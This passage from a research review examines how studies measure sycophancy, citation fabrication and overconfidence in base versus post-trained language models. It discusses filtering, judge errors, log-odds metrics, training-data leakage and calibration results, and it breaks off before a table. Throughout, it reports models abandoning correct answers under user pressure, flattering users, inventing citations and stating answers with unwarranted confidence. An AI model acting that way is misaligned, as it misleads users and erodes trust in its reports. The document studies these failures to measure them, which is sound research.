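One can also calculate how much the discarded responses could matter. Coherent, validating responses made up about 17% of Olmo 3 Base's output (47.1% of the 36% that were coherent). Even if every discarded response would have been validating if coherent, the true rate would be 81%, still below the SFT checkpoint's. So SFT raised validation on these questions regardless of what the discarded responses would have been. The same calculation is inconclusive for a second set of prompts, in which people described a conflict that readers had judged to be their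 own fault. Only 15% of the base model's responses to those prompts passed the filter, so its true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 88%, a range that includes the SFT checkpoint's 74%.

Restricting the answer to a fixed label prevents rambling, but a model may then favor one label regardless of the content. When Yang and colleagues asked only for a verdict on these conflicts, Olmo 3 Base sided with the person at fault in 99.7% of cases and the base version of SmolLM3, a smaller open model, in 0.2%. Each model gave almost the same label to every post, so the figures don't show that one is sycophantic and the other immune. Swapping the labels or the order of the options exposes this bias but requires more runs. Yao and colleagues rotated the options so that the correct answer fell equally often on each letter. They also included prompts that merely mentioned an option ("One of the listed options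 is B"), because the appearance of a letter can raise its probability even when nobody endorses it.

A model that seldom answers has few chances to overclaim. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that OLMo 2 base cited a source in only 5.3% of its responses, against 76% for the Instruct version, so its fabrication rate is low partly because it often failed to do the task. If a base model cites sources in 5 of 100 responses and invents them in all five, while an assistant cites sources in 80 of 100 and invents them in 40, the base model fabricates in 5% of all responses and the assistant in 40%. Among responses with citations, the figures are 100% and 50%. The first pair shows how often a reader will meet an invented source, and the second shows how far to trust a source that appears. Studies should report both, but neither shows what the base model would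 do if it cited as often as the assistant. To learn that, researchers have to get it to cite more often, probably by giving it examples, and the examples may change its behaviour.

Sycophantic agreement can make a model abandon a correct answer only if the model would otherwise have given it. Yao and colleagues therefore scored each model on the questions it had answered correctly without any suggestion, so the question sets can differ between models. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a stricter rule to compare base models with their tuned versions. They kept a question only if both models preferred the right answer to the wrong one, and dropped questions that models couldn't answer in free text even once in 20 attempts.

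This makes the comparison fair but narrow. Their 28,704 paired observations come from just 87 distinct questions, mostly about facts the models could reliably recall. Similar filtering would defeat the purpose of studying fabrication, because models tend to invent facts when they lack the relevant information.

### Errors in the scoring

Simple scoring rules can favour one kind of model. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, counting only the first line of each response lowered the Instruct model's score in chat format, because its responses often began with a preamble. Language-model judges handle such differences better, but they also make mistakes.

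Naboulsi's judge, a language model with web search, re-examined citations that databases had failed to confirm. In a first check of 50 citations, the combined system of databases and judge agreed with hand labels 96% of the time, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a second sample with more fabrications, its accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for calling everything real. Its typical mistake was to call a real citation fabricated, which it had done in 12 of 60 sampled fabrication verdicts. The share of citations it called fabricated also rose during the study, from 37% in the first 16,500 judgments to 49% in the next 7,500, and stayed there, although the mix of citations hardly changed.

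A fair comparison requires a judge with the same error rates on both models. Suppose a base model fabricates in 10% of its responses and its tuned version in 50%, and for both models the judge misses 20% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of honest responses. The measured rates will be 17% and 45%, so the true difference of 40 points shrinks to 28. Now suppose both models fabricate 10% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of the tuned model's honest responses because they contain more detail to dispute. The measured rates will be 17% and 35%, a false difference of 18 points.

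Naboulsi tested whether the judge's drift had affected some training stages more than others and found no sign of it (p = 0.83). But the test would not detect a judge that was harsher on tuned models throughout. To rule that out, researchers would have to check a sample from each stage by hand. Hand labels can be wrong too, and Naboulsi did all the hand labelling here, so we don't know how often someone else would have agreed.

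Reading the answer probabilities makes a judge unnecessary. Yao and colleagues ended each multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. This works even for a base model that would ramble after its answer. To check that the probabilities matched what the models wrote, they let the models continue writing. The written letter was the most probable one at least 98.5% of the time, except for the base versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5. The Mistral base model wrote no letter on up to a tenth of prompts in some datasets, so its probabilities on those prompts describe an answer it would not have given.

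The method covers only a single token, so it can't show whether a model would change its answer after reasoning. It is also of little use for studying fabrication, because a model needs to write free text to invent something like a court case, and here it only picks one of four lettered options.

### Gap, push and flip

Answer probabilities also let Yao and colleagues separate a suggestion's influence from the lead that the model's answer already had. They define two quantities, using natural logarithms:

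gap = ln(probability of the model's own answer) − ln(probability of the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

The gap is the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested answer, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. With more than two options, a push that large may still not cause a flip, because a third option can be the most probable.

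Suppose a user suggests the same wrong answer to a base model and its tuned version, and the probabilities of the remaining options don't change:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of own answer, before | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of suggested answer, before | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Gap before | 0.69 | 3.46 |
| Push | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gap after | −0.31 | 1.96 |
| Probability of own answer, after | 0.38 | 0.86 |
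| Probability of suggested answer, after | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion shifts the tuned model's log-odds more, yet only the base model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues found that post-training makes models much firmer in their answers, so they report the shift in log-odds alongside the flip rate.

A larger push may mean only that the model's probabilities are more extreme. Multiplying all of a model's log-odds by four makes every gap and every push four times as large, but the model still flips on exactly the same questions. De Marez and colleagues address this problem in their comparison of base and tuned models. The tuned models' gaps were spread 3.9 times as widely, and suggestions also moved those models further, by a median of 2.67 units. But when the researchers divided each push by the spread of that model's gaps, they could no longer detect a reliable difference.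 If the tuned model in the table had gaps spread 3.9 times as widely as the base model's, its push of 1.5 would be equivalent to 0.38 on the base model's scale, below the base model's 1.0.

The same problem affects comparisons at equal gaps, which Yao and colleagues use so that a large gap doesn't hide a suggestion's influence. If tuning only multiplies log-odds by four, a suggestion that shifts the base model's log-odds by 1 shifts the tuned model's by 4. At a gap of 2, the tuned model then flips and the base model doesn't, even though the two models flip on the same questions. It is therefore worth also comparing flips on identical questions, or comparing each model's firmest fifth of answers with the other's.

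Neither quantity can be measured when a user objects without naming an alternative, because there is no suggested answer whose probability could rise. For these objections, Yao and colleagues instead count how often a model abandons a correct answer.

### When training stages leak into each other

Even with all these controls, a base model may be a poor baseline because it may already have learned from assistants. Qwen2.5 is the clearest example. Gupta and colleagues gave models misleading cues, such as a hint at a wrong answer or a fake earlier reply, and counted how often they switched from a correct answer to the cued one. In four of five model families, the base version switched at most 4% as often as the tuned version. In the fifth, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B switched about 5,580 times and the Instruct version about 3,680. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations made the Qwen2.5-72B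 base model fabricate more, as it did with tuned models, while three base models from other families fabricated less.

A likely reason is the pretraining data. Gupta and colleagues point out that, according to Qwen's technical report, Qwen used earlier Instruct models to filter that data and write some of it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to such synthetic text and warns that these models may not represent base models in general. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mathematics versions also trained on questions joined to their answers. Nobody has tested whether this text causes the flips, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that comparing checkpoints can't test this. A proper test would require pretraining a second Qwen2.5 without the synthetic text.

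If the explanation is right, comparing Qwen2.5's stages is misleading, because a behaviour that appears before post-training may come from the post-training of an earlier Qwen model rather than from ordinary text. Leaving Qwen out doesn't fully solve the problem, because other base models may have the same history. Meta, for example, hasn't published the pretraining data for Llama 3.1. As a rough screen, researchers can check how often a base model answers questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often among the models that Liu and colleagues tried, and they called it "a nearly pure base model" for that reason. Where developers release early checkpoints, as with Olmo 3, researchers can also start the comparison from a checkpoint that precedes any deliberately added instruction data.

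SFT data can also carry the effects of preference training, because many SFT responses come from assistants that had already been through it. A stage comparison will attribute any sycophancy passed on this way to SFT. This matters for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that preference training plays a minor part. As a preliminary check, they scored a public dataset of human preferences for its similarity to sycophantic text, and it scored lower than the SFT data. But that score describes the text in the dataset, not what a model learns when developers train it to win people's approval.

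To separate the two influences, researchers could take one assistant before and after preference training, have both versions answer the same prompts, and fine-tune two copies of a single base model, each on one version's replies. If the copy trained on the later version's replies were more sycophantic, the effect of preference training would have reached it through the SFT data. Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints are public, so outsiders could already try this on a small scale.

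## Confidence before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether the probabilities the company's base models assigned to answers matched how often those answers were correct. They gave models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

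They also tested a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference optimization that uses a reward model trained on people's comparisons. Its calibration was very poor, but dividing the log-odds between its answers by 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. With two options, the division turns a probability of 95% into 76% and 60% into 54%. It never changes which answer ranks higher, so the tuned model must have kept much of its information about which answers were likely to be right.

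OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) documented a similar loss of calibration, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reported that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities. Developers have since stopped publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. The later evidence therefore comes mostly from outsiders testing open models.

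### Calibration over meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, but in free text the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples 50 responses to each question and groups them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The paper reports more than 650 evaluations on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

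Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, and small models did as well as large ones. As in Kalai and colleagues' argument, pretraining tends to remove miscalibration that is easy to correct. To correct overconfidence in an answer, a model must lower the probability of every phrasing of that answer, so it must be able to predict before its first word how likely it is to reach each answer. It can do this for a country's capital but not for a long calculation. As expected, base models that reasoned through mathematics problems before answering were poorly calibrated, though underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

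Tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The theory doesn't predict this for every kind of post-training, because SFT uses the same prediction loss as pretraining, while preference optimization and RLVR don't. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. These models share a single lineage, and the theory covers only questions like those in the training data, so SFT could still harm calibration in other models or on other kinds of questions.

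### Confident errors in The Alignment Paradox

For a user, the most dangerous miscalibration is a wrong answer that looks certain. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues counted such answers in five pairs of base and tuned models. They asked 22,267 short factual questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which includes many about obscure subjects, and 9,758 from the trivia set TriviaQA. Each model gave its most probable answer. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and defined a confident error as a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. In a blind check of 500 confident errors, two annotators confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes.

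The table gives each figure first for the base model, then for the tuned one. The share of confident answers that were wrong can be calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Increase | Share of confident answers wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
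| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Part of the increase arises because tuned models give more confident answers of every kind. Mistral 7B gave 2.2 times as many after tuning. More importantly, a quarter of those answers were wrong, when at most 5% should have been. When the researchers sampled again with some randomness, the tuned models repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of their confident errors, so asking twice would often fail to expose them.

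In the main results, accuracy fell in every pair, which would produce more confident errors even if confidence stayed the same. This effect is small, since Mistral 7B gave only 22% more wrong answers after tuning but 14 times as many confident wrong answers. A bigger concern is that the results are inconsistent, which makes the size of the increase in confident errors much less certain than its direction. A breakdown by dataset gives the Mistral 7B base model an accuracy of 28.5% on PopQA and 45.1% on TriviaQA, which cannot average to the 52.3% in the main results. In that breakdown, tuning raised accuracy. Confident errors still increased, but by a factor of 25.9 for Mistral 7B instead of 14.1, and 10.0 for Qwen3 8B instead of 35.4. For the older Llama 3 8B, which appears only in the breakdown, 5.9% of the tuned model's confident answers were wrong, hardly more than its confidence would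 imply.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat template was responsible, using three of the models:

| Confident errors | Base model | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 (13.7× base) |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 (6.0× base) |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 (4.1× base) |

The paper concludes that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but its own counts support this less clearly. Without the template, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The paper also describes the prompts for the base models and the tuned models without a template as identical, but they weren't. The base models received an instruction to reply with only a name, followed by two solved examples, while the tuned models received just the question. An instruction and examples affect how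 long an answer is and how it begins, which affects the measured confidence. The test shows that the template isn't the whole cause, but it can't determine how much of the effect comes from the template and how much from the weights.

The confidence measure can also overstate a model's confidence in a name, because once the model has produced the first token, the rest is often nearly certain. If a name has four tokens and the last three have a probability of 1, the geometric mean reaches 0.95 when the first token has a probability of only 0.81 (0.95⁴). A perfectly calibrated model could then be wrong 19% of the time on answers that count as 95% confident. The measure inflates base models' confidence in the same way, so comparing them with post-trained models is fair if both give answers of similar length, but a full sentence can score quite differently from a bare name.

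*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the falling accuracy and the differences in answer length. It took answers that tuned models had written and measured the average token probability that the base model gave to the same words. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B, from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B. The answers and their accuracy were identical, so the improvement must come from the probabilities. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the base models were not well calibrated either, with errors between 0.23 and 0.32.

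### Which stage sharpens confidence most

Huang and colleagues tracked confident errors across the training stages of Tülu 3, which starts from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The models' answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so length has little effect on the comparison. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads probability over possible first tokens.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers wrong | First-token entropy |
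|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.2% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

SFT produced the largest fall in entropy and the largest proportional increase in confident errors, while DPO added the largest number of them. Although RLVR rewards only accuracy, it still increased confident errors by 37%.

In the Mistral lineage, DPO had a much larger effect than SFT. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT checkpoint 13 and the DPO checkpoint 655. The SFT count is misleadingly low because that model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in wording kept most answers below the 0.95 confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. The log-odds gap between the two most probable first tokens changed little with SFT (from 1.59 to 1.47) but rose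 to 3.85 with DPO.

First-token entropy fell by 37% during SFT, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that SFT already makes the model commit to an answer. But learning to open replies with "The" also lowers first-token entropy, whatever the model knows about the question. Nakkiran and colleagues remove this effect by grouping answers by meaning, and they found SFT much less harmful than DPO in a closely related set of checkpoints. In the Tülu lineage, where answers were mostly bare names, SFT seems to have made wrong answers more confident. The two lineages used different SFT data, so the effect of SFT probably depends on the training examples.

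Results for Olmo 2 also show that the damage to calibration isn't confined to one post-training method. Tan and colleagues plotted the model's calibration on TriviaQA after each post-training stage, and every tuned checkpoint was worse calibrated than the base model.

The DPO loss gives a mathematical reason to suspect DPO in particular of making models overconfident. Let m measure how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.127 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4. Increasing m always lowers the loss, so no finite m minimizes it. This holds for the responses in the training pairs, and only an experiment can show whether the sharpening spreads to unrelated factual questions.

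Huang and colleagues gave the Instruct version of Mistral 7B more DPO training on 3,000 pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight, while its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.8%. When they capped m, it made 1,559 after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. Prolonged preference training can therefore cause confident errors by itself. But one pass added almost none, so the experiment doesn't explain the 1,615 that the model already made.

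On this evidence, preference optimization sharpens confidence most overall. Its effect is clearly the largest in the Mistral lineage and roughly equal to that of SFT in the Tülu lineage. RLVR has the smallest effect in the one lineage where all three stages can be compared. Preference optimization probably sharpens confidence partly because reward models tend to score confident responses higher, although DPO can sharpen probabilities without a reward model.

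### Stated percentages and confident wording

So far, confidence has meant token probability, which most users never see. Researchers can read it from any base model. They can also ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability it gives the word "true". They can ask for a percentage too, but the answer is harder to interpret, since the model may just produce a number that often appears in such a sentence. Tone in free text is even weaker evidence of confidence, because a base model continues in whatever style the prompt sets.

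Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared several of these signals in six pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and ran the tuned models both with and without the chat template. The averages of their calibration errors over the six pairs are:

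| Signal | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In the first row, tuning made calibration worse even though accuracy rose by 3.7 points without the template and another 1.1 with it. Calibration can therefore worsen without a fall in accuracy. The template added only 0.03 to the error, a much smaller share than in *The Alignment Paradox*. The answers in the first row were always one letter, so the template couldn't change their length.

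The calibration error of the stated percentages was already 0.39 in base models, nearly two thirds of what it was after tuning. The researchers asked about all four options in turn, so only a quarter of the proposed answers were right. Underconfidence alone could then produce an error of at most 0.25, so the base models' stated percentages must often have been too high. Pretraining can therefore produce a model whose token probabilities are well calibrated but whose stated confidence isn't. A plausible reason is that people who write a percentage beside an answer tend to write a high one, and the model imitates them.

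All four signals worsened with tuning in every pair, but adding the chat template could improve one signal and worsen another. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the calibration error of the letter probabilities from 0.12 to 0.17 and lowered that of the stated percentages from 0.65 to 0.51. For Gemma 3 27B, it made the percentages worse and the choices on the verbal scale better. No single signal is always best for a tuned model. In 13 of 15 comparisons in *BaseCal*, Tan and colleagues found that a tuned model's stated confidence in its answer was better calibrated than its average token probability. But on MMLU, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked about wrong options that the model hadn't chosen, the percentages were much worse calibrated than the letter probabilities.

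### Confidence in the model's own answers

A tuned model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question and a proposed answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. On average, placing it in the assistant's turn raised the probability of "true" by 16 percentage points, the stated percentage by 18 and the position on the verbal scale by the equivalent of 27. The effect varied widely between models, with the stated percentage rising by 35 points in Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 in Llama 3.1 70B.

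The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest remedying it by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This improved calibration for all six models, though not always significantly. The difference alone doesn't show whether models overrate their own answers or underrate a user's, but lowering their confidence helps either way because it was too high to begin with. Models' lower confidence in a user's answer doesn't necessarily conflict with their tendency to give in to users, because in this test the user only proposed an answer and didn't object to one the model had already given.

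Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models have no explicit way to distinguish text they wrote from text someone else wrote. The turn markers in a chat template supply a cue, and models learn what an assistant's turn looks like mostly in post-training, so this bias probably originates there. A direct test would give base models the same answers under plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant".

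### When sharper probabilities become overclaiming

A higher probability doesn't necessarily change what a user reads. Suppose a base model gives its best answer a probability of 40% and its tuned version gives the same answer 96%. If both always output their most probable answer, they write the same words. The tuned model's answer is no stronger a claim, because the probability isn't part of the text.

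The difference in confidence matters when something depends on it. A product that withholds answers below a certain confidence would withhold the first answer and show the second. If the product samples its answers, a user who asks the first model the same question several times will get different replies and may become suspicious, while the second model will nearly always repeat its answer.

Some of this damage is reversible. Tan and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit a single temperature for each tuned model and dataset, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with their temperature of 2.5. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.02 on TriviaQA and from 0.45 to 0.05 on Natural Questions. A developer could apply such a correction before using the probabilities, but it does not change the model's most probable answer or stop the model from making false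 statements without a hedge.

Whether overconfidence comes from pretraining or post-training therefore depends on the measure of confidence. Overconfident token probabilities come mainly from post-training, especially preference optimization. The confidence percentages a model states are already too high in base models, and post-training makes them worse. Users are more likely to act on the stated percentage, so a developer who restored the base model's token probabilities would still have to teach the model to report its confidence accurately.

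## Agreement with users at each training stage

The dispute over where agreement with users comes from began with a test by Perez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They gave models short biographies in which a person states a view, then asks a question with two possible answers, one of which matches it. In one item, a language researcher called Mark says he disagrees with the claim that work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track, then asks the model whether most of it is. A model that ignored such statements would side with the user about half the time. As Yao and colleagues recount, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps unsurprising, since people on discussion sites often talk to others who share their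 views.

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, asked OpenAI's base models the questions about language research and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The average probability of the user's side was 53.7% for the base model davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed. Two differences in method did not explain the conflict with Perez and colleagues' results. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the matching answer was more probable, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged the probabilities, but counting gave very similar results. Ending the prompt with Anthropic's wording, "I believe the best answer is", moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%.

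Some readers suspected that Anthropic's model with "zero steps of RLHF" wasn't a pure base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model fine-tuned to behave as if it had just read fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and such a model might well agree with users. Perez replied that the study had used no such step. The suspicion has no direct support, and the difference between the two companies' models remains unexplained. Their pretraining data may have differed, but outsiders can't check this.

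Wei and colleagues (2023) found agreement with users in Google's base PaLM models of 62 billion parameters or more. Agreement increased with model size, and instruction tuning increased it further. Yang and colleagues later tested three newer base models on the Perez questions. On the items about language research, SmolLM3 agreed with the user in 66.7% of the answers that took a clear side, Llama 3.1 in 73.9% and Olmo 3 in 78.1%. These rates are all well above those nostalgebraist found for OpenAI's models, but the methods differed. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge free-text answers and discarded those that took no clear side, while nostalgebraist measured the probabilities the models gave to each answer. The training data of newer base models also probably contains far more text by or about AI assistants, and Olmo 3's developers included some deliberately. The results therefore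 show that current base models agree with users' opinions, but not that training on human writing alone would produce this agreement.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Opinions have no correct answer, so agreement with them might just be a reasonable prediction of what comes next in a conversation between like-minded people. Yao and colleagues instead tested 13 checkpoints on factual questions. The checkpoints come from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which shares Llama's base), Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including 20 questions from each subject in MMLU. They preceded each question with a sentence naming one of the options, and varied who made the claim and how strongly. The speaker could be the user, a professor, a stranger, or a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time".

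All the base models moved towards the option the sentence named. Some speakers also had more effect than others, in much the same order as in the tuned descendants. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Across five lineages and four datasets, that gives 200 comparisons, and in 196 of them the same sentence had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. If the two models' orders were unrelated, about 100 would be expected to match.

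This is good evidence that the pattern exists before post-training, but the effect in base models is modest. Mentioning an option had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. In base models, the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds beyond a mention, enough to turn an even choice between two options into 73% against 27%. An unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a mention. Much of the apparent deference in base models is therefore a response to seeing the option's letter.

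In three of the four model families, the differences between speakers were several times larger in the released models than in the base model. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a claim from a professor or a user had an effect two to four units larger than a mention did. The Llama 3.1 family, including Tülu 3, showed roughly the same differences as its base model. Some of the increase may reflect only the more extreme probabilities of tuned models, since post-training also multiplied the lead of the model's own answer by between two and twenty. Because of these larger leads, tuned models changed their answers less often than their base models did.

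The way models treat unreliable speakers is harder to explain as post-training only amplifying base-model behavior. Base models did not consistently give less weight to claims from a speaker known to be wrong, but the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 14 to 72 billion parameters reduced the claim's effect by about four units in the chat format. Amplification alone would not produce this reduction if the base models lacked it, so post-training probably taught these models to distrust unreliable sources. A count of changed answers could easily miss this improvement.

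Yao and colleagues also found that deference didn't grow with model size, although Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues had found that agreement with users' opinions did. The user's claim moved Llama 3.1 by two to four units at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Larger base models gave a professor more weight relative to the user. The user's claim had 0.5 units more effect than the professor's in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and 0.5 units less in the largest. So if larger models agree more with opinions, it isn't because they give more weight to whatever the user says.

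### Giving up an answer in conversation

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues let the model answer first and then sent the user's objection, which in its simplest form was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". They divided the questions into fifths by the size of the lead that the model's correct answer had, then counted how often the model abandoned that answer in each fifth.

When each model's correct answers are divided into fifths by firmness, the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave up at most 20% of the answers in any fifth, and almost none in the firmest. Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20% only in its two least firm fifths. The released models gave up more than half of the answers in their least firm fifth, and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of them. In the firmest fifth, the released models gave up between 6% and 52%. Every tuned checkpoint with a measurable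 base gave up answers more often than that base did, though Mistral Instruct's rate was close to its base's in the firmest fifth.

The models already capitulated to users after SFT, so preference training can't be the only cause, and it doesn't always make capitulation worse. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint abandoned its answers most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose across SFT, DPO and the final stage, although there was no usable base model for comparison.

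There are two reasons for caution about the firmness of base models. First, a base model may keep its answer because it is copying the letter it wrote a few lines earlier, as models trained only to predict text commonly do, without treating the user's message as an objection. Second, the evidence is mixed. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned answers about half the time after a bare challenge. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested were also less firm on the one dataset with only two options per question. This may not be a real exception, because with two options, "I don't think that's right" effectively names the other answer.

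Naming an alternative makes a large difference. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question. The SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 gave up every one of their firmest answers, and Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of theirs.

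A model that treated the user's claim as evidence would give way more readily when it was less sure. These three models gave way almost regardless of how sure they were, so Yao and colleagues call their behaviour compliance with disagreement. Qwen2.5 Instruct, by contrast, gave up almost all its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest ones, fewer than its base model did. Post-training can evidently produce a model that gives way less when it is more certain, though the comparison can't show which part of Qwen's training was responsible.

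Base models can also switch answers when the user names an alternative. Llama 3.1's base model switched on about half of the questions, regardless of how strongly it had favored its first answer, while Mistral's switched on almost none of the questions where it had favored its first answer most strongly. The claim that post-training produces capitulation therefore holds best for objections that don't name an alternative, and it covers only two-turn exchanges with single-letter answers.

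### Three open pipelines and three benchmarks

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) studied how much preference training adds to several kinds of sycophancy. They tested every major checkpoint of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), and concluded that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training.

Their first benchmark, SycEval, tests factual answers. Each model answered 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. For each correct answer, GPT-5.5 generated a wrong one with false support, and the researchers presented it in four increasingly elaborate forms: a plain assertion, a claim of expertise, an explanation, and a fake citation with an abstract. They used each form once as a reply to the model's answer and once as a note before the question in a fresh prompt. The score is the share of all attempts that turned a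 correct answer into a wrong one. It therefore combines giving up an answer in conversation with deferring to a claim in the prompt, which Yao and colleagues treated separately.

On SycEval, the SFT checkpoints in all three families scored lower on average than their base models, but their rates fell in mathematics and rose in medicine. Tülu 3's rate fell from 54.6% to 27.6% in mathematics and rose from 61.2% to 79.6% in medicine. Olmo 3's rate in medicine rose by less than three points. A tuned model can often check a sum by working it out again, which may protect it in mathematics, but it can't check a medical fact this way.

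The second benchmark is Perez and colleagues' set of opinion questions on philosophy, politics and language research. The third, ELEPHANT, measures "social sycophancy", which covers emotional validation, vague or indirect advice, and acceptance of the assumptions in a user's message. The combined score rose steeply by the end of SFT, for example from 52.9% to 83.9% in Olmo 3.

Most of that rise has little to do with agreement about facts or opinions. Acceptance of the user's assumptions accounted for less than one of Olmo 3's 31 points, because the base model already accepted them in 86.2% of its coherent responses. The rest came from validation and indirectness. An assistant that opens with "That sounds really hard" has learned to be supportive, and it can be too supportive without endorsing anything false. ELEPHANT is good evidence that SFT teaches this supportive manner, but weak evidence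 about sycophantic agreement as defined here.

### A share of the level, not of the rise

The paper's main result is that SFT checkpoints reach at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score on every benchmark. The arithmetic is right, but it compares total scores rather than increases over the base model. The lowest ratio comes from Tülu 3 on the opinion questions, where the SFT checkpoint scored 84.8% and the DPO checkpoint 92.0%. The base model had already scored 72.1%, so even if SFT had changed nothing, its checkpoint would have reached 78% of the DPO score.

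The contribution of each stage is clearer from the changes between checkpoints. For the opinion questions, in percentage points, they are:

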